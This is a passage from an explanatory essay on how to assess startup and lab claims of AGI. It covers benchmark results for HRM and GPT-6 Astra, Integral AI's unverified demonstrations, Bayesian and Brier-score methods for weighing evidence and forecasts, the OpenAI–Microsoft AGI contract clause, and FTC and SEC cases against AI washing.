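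Sapient's researchers told ARC Prize that giving the model the examples directly had worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but that the codes worked better on ARC's small one. The limitation may therefore apply only to this version of HRM, though ARC Prize did not test the researchers' claim.

ARC Prize published its analysis on 15 August 2025. In November the company's co-founder William Chen still credited the architecture, according to *Two Gen Zers turned down millions from Elon Musk* (Roytburg, 2025). He said of the model, "It's not guessing. It's thinking", and the founders were confident that they would be the first to achieve AGI. The hidden test supports a narrower claim, that a very small and cheap system can learn to solve a fair share of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles from their examples. An investor who believed the founders' explanation would be paying mainly for the architecture,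 which contributed less than any other part of the system.

### GPT-6 Astra and its two harnesses

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize ran these tests itself on items it does not publish, as it did for HRM's 32%. Both of Astra's scores are correct, and the dispute is about which one to use.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model receives the game as input, selects an action and selects which notes to keep for later. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and uses compaction, which summarises the earlier part of a long session so that the model can continue. ARC Prize found that the adapter affected Astra's score more than how long the model reasoned. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter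 when its reasoning effort was set to "none", well above its best score without the adapter. The best run with the adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 without it.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes the case for the adapter, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness at the time discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. Keeping the reasoning and adding compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products and trains its models to work with them, and people playing the same games also remember their plans between moves.

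The argument for the Standard harness is that it allows a fair comparison between companies and lets outsiders read everything the model carries forward. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Some critics called the adapter proprietary, but The Next Web pointed out that any developer can use the features behind it. However, those features only work with OpenAI's models.

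The 99.9% score is relevant to a customer who will use Astra with these settings, and the 62.7% score is relevant to someone comparing Astra with a rival tested on the Standard harness. Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. OpenAI printed Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and mentioned Astra's different harness only in a footnote. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement.

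Both percentages compare Astra's efficiency with a human baseline, rather than giving the share of games it solved. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so even the lower of Astra's two scores may be above the average person's, although it comes from different games.

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a full score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of ordinary life lacks. A ten-year-old who joins a playground game, for example, has to cope with players who argue about the rules and change them. Other systems can also get close to a full score with enough support. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, but The Next Web reports that it cleared every level using a harness that Nvidia built.

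### What Integral AI has shown

The only evidence for Integral AI's "AGI-capable model" is demonstrations. RoboHorizon's *Integral AI Claims AGI Breakthrough With 'World Model'* (2025) describes two. In one, the model learned Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, just by playing it. Sokoban requires planning because one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves later. In the other, a project for Honda's research arm, the system coordinated logistics and planning tools. Integral AI also said in its press release that robots "were observed acquiring new skills in real-world environments" without supervision.

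The company did not say in the release who observed the robots, which skills they learned, how often they failed or how much energy they used, although energy is one of its three criteria for AGI. It wrote those criteria itself and announced in the same release that it had met them. Learning Sokoban from scratch would be an achievement, but it is weak evidence of generality. In 2019 DeepMind's program MuZero learned chess and Go without knowing the rules, and few people called it AGI.

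A later interview also makes it less clear what the robots had achieved. In March 2026, Lee reported in *Ex-Google AI researcher launches robotics startup 'Integral AI' in Tokyo* that the company had worked with the car-parts maker Denso since 2021 on robots that learn by watching demonstrations. Its chief executive, Jad Tarifi, said the next step was for a robot to hear a request such as "make a coffee" and teach itself how to do it. But the company had said in December that its robots could already do something that sounds similar. Perhaps only the spoken request was new, but outsiders have no results they can use to check.

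TecnoAndroid's *AGI a Tokyo* noted after the announcement that Integral AI had published no detailed data or peer-reviewed article. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test either. Tarifi planned to launch a model called Genesis in 2026, but there seems to be no report of a launch yet. If Genesis comes out, outsiders may be able to try it.

### Weighing the evidence with Bayes' rule

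Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change an assessor's estimate. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | claim true) ÷ P(evidence | claim false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an assessor initially gives a startup's claim to match ten-year-olds a 1% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that a company with such a system would produce an impressive demonstration 90% of the time, and a company without one 45% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 45 = 2, so an impressive demonstration raises the odds to 2 to 99, which is a probability of 2 ÷ 101, or about 2%.

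Now suppose instead that the system passes a held-out test that 90% of systems matching ten-year-olds would pass, but only 1.8% of other systems. The ratio is 50, and the probability rises to 50 ÷ 149, or about 34%. The claim is still more likely false than true because so few claims like this are true to begin with. Among 10,000 startups making them, only 100 would have a system that matches the children, and 90 of those would pass. About 178 of the other 9,900 would also pass.

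| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressive demonstration | 2 | 2% | 18% |
| Pass on a held-out test | 50 | 34% | 85% |
| No outside test after ten months | 2/3 | 0.7% | 7% |

The last row applies to a company in Integral AI's position. If 60% of small companies with a true claim would go ten months without an outside test, and 90% of those with a false claim would too, then the lack of a test is only slight evidence against the claim.

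An assessor can multiply the likelihood ratios for several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent, both assuming the claim is true and assuming it is false. Three videos from one company are not independent, because whatever makes one misleading probably affects the others. The ratio also depends on the exact claim. Astra's score is strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar puzzle games, but much weaker evidence that it matches a ten-year-old at everything. HRM's 32% on hidden puzzles supported Sapient's reported score, but it was almost no evidence that the brain-inspired design was responsible, since a standard design did nearly as well.

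### Testing without giving away the invention

Companies have good reasons for publishing little. Integral AI had raised about $5.5 million by March 2026, and a competitor with a thousand times as much money could quickly copy a published method. Standard benchmarks can also miss what is new about a system. Danaylov contrasted Tarifi's model, which is supposed to build up concepts and keep learning, with "cramming benchmarks". OpenAI's experience with Sol shows that even a large company's model can score far too low when the test software doesn't suit it.

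A company can keep its method secret and still let outsiders test how well its system works. ARC Prize requires specially built systems such as HRM to be open source, cost less than $10,000 to run and finish within 12 hours. A company with a secret method can't meet the first requirement, but ARC Prize also tests commercial models from OpenAI and others without seeing their code. A startup could offer outsiders the same kind of access, letting them send tasks and receive answers.

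The company would run its system on a machine that the tester watches, so that no employee could step in, and the tester would never see the code, the training data or the model's internal numbers. The company could choose the harness as long as it disclosed what information the harness stores and which tools it provides. To deal with the complaint about benchmarks, the company would choose half of the kinds of task, and the tester would choose the other half and write every item. The report would give the results for each half separately. Since the company might record the tasks, the tester could use them only once.

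A confidentiality agreement would cover the design but not the results. Both sides would agree beforehand that the tester will publish the score, the cost and the number of attempts whatever the outcome, and the company could add a reply. For a robot, the tester could bring a sealed list of skills to the company's laboratory and open it on the day of the test. A company could still cite a lack of time or money as a reason to decline such an offer, but not the need to protect its invention.

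## Holding a company to its date and its words

An outside test can only show what a system does now. Many companies instead promise what it will do in a year or two, which nobody can test until then. An assessor can still check how earlier promises turned out. An investor or customer can also write the promise into a contract, or sue the company if it made false claims.

### Dates that have already passed

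The table shows how five forecasts stood in early October 2026.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimera Systems | June 2017 | Nigel will read and write at an elementary-school level | June 2018 | No published evidence that it did |
| Elon Musk | April 2024 | AGI within two years | April 2026 | Missed, by most definitions |
| Elon Musk | May 2024 | AGI "next year" | End of 2025 | Missed, by most definitions |
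| Elon Musk | December 2025 | xAI could reach AGI as early as 2026 | No latest date | Cannot fail |
| Peter Voss | Around the turn of 2025–26 | Adult-level AGI in 18 to 24 months, given about 50 more people | No date until he hires them | Open |

Kimera Systems' forecast for its assistant, Nigel, was the easiest to check, because any school could have given Nigel a reading test in June 2018. The company called the forecast an expectation rather than a promise. It said Nigel learned by observing how people used their devices, but it did not explain how this would teach Nigel to write.

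Musk's predicted date for AGI has moved, and in December 2025 it was at least as far off as it had been 19 months earlier. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) reports that when Logan Kilpatrick of Google asked him in May 2024 how long AGI would take, he answered "Next year". In December 2025 he reportedly told his staff at xAI that the company could reach AGI within a couple of years, perhaps in 2026.

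Musk would have had no reason to give a new date if he thought AGI had arrived. This weakens the defense that he was right the first time because AGI did exist by the end of 2025 by the standard of the four academics who wrote in *Nature*.

He has also used the term differently when it suited him. In early 2024 he sued OpenAI and alleged that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had already reached AGI, according to Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*. The allegation helped his case because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. By May he was telling Kilpatrick that AGI was still a year away.

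### Conditions, milestones and later definitions

Voss has a legitimate reason for making his forecast conditional. He wrote it partly for potential backers, and he says the company is looking for a strategic partner, has already identified tasks for the extra staff, and sees no fundamental problems left to solve. But if the company never finds a partner, the forecast can never be proved wrong. An assessor should treat it like a bet that is void unless the condition holds, and should add a deadline for meeting the condition, for example, "If Aigo has 60 staff by 30 June 2027, it will have an adult-level system by 30 June 2029."

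An outsider also needs to know how likely the condition is. If Aigo has a 25% chance of hiring the 50 people and then a 40% chance of success, the chance of success by that route is 10%. The 40% matters more to a partner who would pay for the staff, because the partner can make the condition true. Assuming $200,000 per person per year, 50 people would cost $20 million over two years.

Intermediate milestones would let the partner find out sooner whether the plan is working. When Voss wrote, Aigo's system was on its way to the level of a five-year-old. If an adult level means 18, the system has to advance 13 age levels in at most 24 months, or one level in less than two months. Voss expects learning to speed up as the system needs less teaching, so he doesn't have to promise a steady pace. He could still commit to the system reaching a seven-year-old's score on a named test by the six-month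 mark, when the partner would have spent about $5 million.

Suppose the partner gives the plan a 10% chance of being sound, and expects a sound plan to meet the first milestone 90% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, meeting the milestone raises the chance that the plan is sound to 25%, and missing it lowers the chance to less than 2%. But the milestone has to be a step towards the final goal. Nigel learned to silence phones in cinemas, but this was not evidence that it would soon be able to read.

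A company can also keep a date and define the goal later. In late 2025 The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki were aiming for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and would "define what that means" then. Replacing AGI with research as the goal is an improvement, since outsiders can examine research. But a definition written in 2028 could describe whatever OpenAI has by then.

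### Rating forecasts with the Brier score

Forecasters who state probabilities leave a record that others can score. The usual method comes from the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for rating weather forecasts. For n forecasts, with p as the stated probability and o as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = ((p<sub>1</sub> − o<sub>1</sub>)² + … + (p<sub>n</sub> − o<sub>n</sub>)²) ÷ n

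A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose that two companies each set themselves five milestones and each meet one. The first company had given every milestone a 90% chance, and the second had given every milestone 30%:

First company: (0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) ÷ 5 = 0.65

Second company: (0.7² + 4 × 0.3²) ÷ 5 = 0.17

The two companies achieved the same amount, but the second gave a much better idea of what to expect. The score also rewards honesty. If a founder believes that an event has probability q but announces p, the founder can expect a score of:

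(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The expected score is lowest when p equals q. A founder who believes the probability is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 if they say 30% and 0.57 if they say 90%.

A single score means little. Musk gave Grok 5 a 10% chance of being the first AGI. If it isn't, he will score 0.01, which is close to the perfect score of 0, but someone who gave it a 1% chance would score 0.0001. Scores are most useful for comparing people who forecast the same events, and AGI is only one event, which may take decades to settle. Milestones help here too, because they provide more events to score.

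Many company forecasts cannot be scored because they include no probability. Dario Amodei, for example, attached none to his "as early as 2026" forecast. An assessor can ask a company for its chance of success by the end of each of the next five years. A company that is serious about its date should have estimated this already, if only to decide how much money to raise.

### Forecasts that were too slow

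Sceptics have made wrong predictions too. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by the middle of 2022 and 52% by 2025. A Google model reached 50% in June 2022, about three years early. Ajeya Cotra's Pokémon forecast also came true months early, by her own judgment.

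These forecasts concerned particular tasks, while Musk, Voss and Kimera predicted general abilities. Perhaps people tend to underestimate progress on single tests, while founders overestimate how soon it will add up to general intelligence. A handful of well-remembered cases can't establish that, but they are enough to show that an assessor shouldn't add ten years to every date a company gives. An assessor should take a company's forecast of a specific score on a specific test more seriously than the same company's forecast of AGI.

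### A contract that depended on AGI

For almost seven years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft made large sums depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In July 2019, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and that OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" (OpenAI, 2019). Greg Brockman, who wrote the announcement, described an AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person.

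The 36-page contract defines AGI differently, by performance at most economically valuable work, in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter. It became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's case against Altman, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. A system that did most office and factory jobs better than people, but was not a world expert in anything, might be AGI under the contract but not under the announcement.

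In November 2023 VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, which Microsoft's licences would not cover. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, called the arrangement unusual but saw no legal obstacle. Within weeks, after the board had dismissed Altman and he had returned, only one of the six was still a member, though the definition of AGI had not changed.

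The two companies also adopted a financial test. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about a 2023 agreement. Under it, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. At the time, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

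Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but a system's profit doesn't show how intelligent it is. A narrow system could earn $100 billion if it had no competitors, and a general one would earn nothing if its developer gave it away. The test also required only the ability to generate the profits, so the two companies could still have disagreed about whether a system had that ability.

The amount may not have been fixed either. California Insider reported from the trial that Microsoft's target return on its $13 billion investment was $92 billion, and that this would grow by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation. After four increases, it would be about $191 billion before inflation. If the AGI test followed that target, the same system could have qualified in one year but not in a later one.

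In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. TechRadar noted that OpenAI could no longer declare AGI on its own. The panel's verification would end OpenAI's duty to share revenue with Microsoft and could, before 2030, end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods. Microsoft's exclusive rights would also last only until AGI.

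OpenAI did not say in the announcement who would choose the experts or what evidence they would need. The company stood to gain from a positive verdict and could choose when to seek one, because the panel would verify OpenAI's own declaration. Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* later said the arrangement had looked like a recipe for a lawsuit. But the new agreement also left the two companies less to fight over, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI.

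On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms. It would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

The April announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and so did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. They are probably right, since the payments and the exclusive licence no longer depend on AGI.

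The change also reduced the consequences for OpenAI of talking about AGI. In September 2026 Brockman said of AGI, "I do think we're there". Under the terms of October 2025, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel and could have ended the payments to Microsoft. Under the new terms, a declaration would not affect the payments. This does not show that Brockman was insincere, and he had already put the figure at "70 to 80%" a few weeks before the new terms.

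The companies replaced the threshold with calendar dates, a percentage and a cap, all of which an accountant can check. The vague clause had still been useful. Nobody could have written a good test for AGI in 2019, and the two companies cooperated for years without one, then renegotiated when the clause became awkward. A small investor in a startup usually can't force a renegotiation, so the investor's contract should name the test, who runs it, the deadline for running it, and what happens if nobody does.

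### Puffery and factual claims

Someone without such a contract may still have a legal remedy if a company's claim was false. In the United States, much depends on whether the claim was puffery, meaning praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. A café can advertise "the best coffee in the world" without evidence because that is puffery, but it must have a reasonable basis before advertising "half the caffeine of ordinary coffee", which is a factual claim.

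Context can turn puffery into a factual claim. In 2000 a federal appeals court decided that the Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself, but became a misleading factual claim when the chain used it with advertisements that compared its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Pizza Hut still lost, because it had not shown that the claim influenced buyers.

The table applies the distinction to four versions of the ten-year-old claim. A court could disagree with any of these readings.

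| Statement | Probable treatment | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| "Our AI has the wonder of a child" | Puffery | Nothing |
| "Our AI is at the level of a ten-year-old" | Open to dispute | Depends on what buyers take it to mean |
| "Our AI scored above the median of 184 ten-year-olds on this test" | Factual claim | A lower score, or a different group of children |
| "We expect to reach that score by 2028" | Forecast | The company did not believe it, or had no basis for it |

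The closest real case to the ten-year-old claim is that of DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to an online service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*, the company said that customers could sue for assault without a lawyer and that the service could produce "perfectly valid legal documents".

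In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused DoNotPay of deception. It charged that the company had not tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed at the level of a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. Under the settlement, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limitations. The FTC also prohibited it from claiming, without evidence, that it can substitute for any professional service.

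DoNotPay called its product a "robot lawyer" without ever comparing it with human lawyers. A company that sells a tutor or companion "at the level of a ten-year-old" without testing any ten-year-olds would be in a similar position. "Robot lawyer" is vague, so vagueness doesn't always protect a company whose customers will take its wording as a claim about what the product can do. But DoNotPay settled, so no court decided when vague wording counts as such a claim.

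### Cases since DoNotPay

The FTC has continued to bring such cases under the Trump administration. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes a "dual approach" in which the agency has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about their abilities. In December 2025, the agency set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews (Everything-PR, 2026). A month later, it resolved a case about deceptive AI marketing by Growth Cave (DLA Piper, *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”*, 2026).

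Exaggerating what a product's AI does, or claiming AI that it doesn't have, is commonly called "AI washing." Fleischaker wrote in *“Operation AI Comply” 2 Years Later* (2026) that scrutiny of the practice had intensified since 2024. In May 2026 the FTC acted against three marketing companies over an "Active Listening" tool supposedly powered by AI. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counted this as the agency's thirteenth such case since 2024, and noted that seven of the last eight involved claims made to other businesses. The FTC's work can therefore benefit firms that buy AI software as well as private consumers.

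Investors rely on securities law instead. To win a fraud case, they generally have to show that a statement was false or misleading, that it mattered to their decision, and that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Courts usually dismiss suits based on puffery, meaning vague promotional statements. A 1995 law also protects listed companies from many private suits over forecasts if they label them as forecasts and add meaningful warnings. The law does not protect statements about what a system can already do.

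The government's clearest cases have involved hidden human labour. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its voice software for drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the software eliminated human order-taking, but most orders needed human help. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised over $42 million by claiming AI completed customers' purchases, when workers abroad completed nearly all of them by hand.

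A newer case is broader and will probably be harder to prove. In August 2026 a shareholder sued over Microsoft leaders' praise for the success of the company's AI products and its partnership with OpenAI. According to Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*, the suit alleges that Microsoft was meanwhile violating copyright to train its models and falling behind other developers. A court can check how many orders needed human help, but it may regard general praise for a partnership as puffery.

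### How vagueness lowers legal risk

The law gives companies a reason to avoid exact claims. In 2025 the FTC accused a company called Workado of advertising that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate, when tests had found it only 53% accurate on general text. If Workado had called the detector "astonishingly accurate", the FTC would have had a harder case. A lawyer reviewing an announcement about AI at the level of a ten-year-old might likewise advise the company to remove the name of the test, the number of children and the date, which are the details an assessor most needs.

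The effect is unfair to careful companies. If one startup publishes a score and another says only that its system "thinks like a child", the first takes on a legal risk that the second avoids, even if the first company's system is better. Regulators could reduce this unfairness by more often treating comparisons with people as factual claims, as the FTC did with DoNotPay. They would then have to decide what a phrase like "human-level" means to ordinary buyers, which may differ between products.

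Without waiting for regulators, investors can ask the company to put the specific version of its claim into the investment agreement as a warranty. A warranty is a statement of fact that entitles investors to compensation if it is untrue. A refusal doesn't prove that the claim is false, because a cautious lawyer might advise against warranting even a true claim.

### Why founders make bold and vague claims

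Startup founders raising money have good reason to describe an enormous success, and little reason to mention how unlikely it is, because investors can lose no more than they invest but can gain many times as much. A company with a 5% chance of being worth $10 billion has an expected value of $500 million, ten times that of a company with a 50% chance of being worth $100 million. Gizmodo argued that the prospect of AGI helps drive investment in AI, and reported that Musk had told xAI's staff to expect $20 billion to $30 billion in funding per year.

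Experienced investors know this and discount what founders tell them. The discount also applies to honest founders, who may then feel they have to exaggerate to get a fair hearing. A published record of past forecasts would help honest founders, because investors could see whose numbers needed less of a discount.

Founders also have reasons that have little to do with money. An ambitious goal can keep a research team from drifting into easier work. In 2019 OpenAI said that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but would have meant changing its focus, so it chose to license its technology instead. Voss writes that his team at Aigo had a promising AGI prototype around the same time, but turned to call-centre software and added so many hand-written rules that it stepped into what he calls the "Narrow AI Trap".

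Voss's commercial technology has brought in more than $100 million in revenue, by his account. The company shifted its focus back to AGI in late 2024 and then removed those rules. Its willingness to give less attention to a business that sells is some evidence that Voss believes in his goal, but not that he will reach it in 24 months.

Another defence of vagueness is that nobody knows exactly what AGI is. An OpenAI blog post from February 2023, which VentureBeat quoted, described the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". If ability rises gradually and unevenly, any exact threshold will be partly arbitrary, and a careful founder may not want to imply that it isn't.

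This is a good reason not to insist on one definition for the whole field, but a company should still define its own promise. Voss could publish the names of the tests behind his "5-year-old cognition", and the scores he expects on them, without settling what intelligence is.
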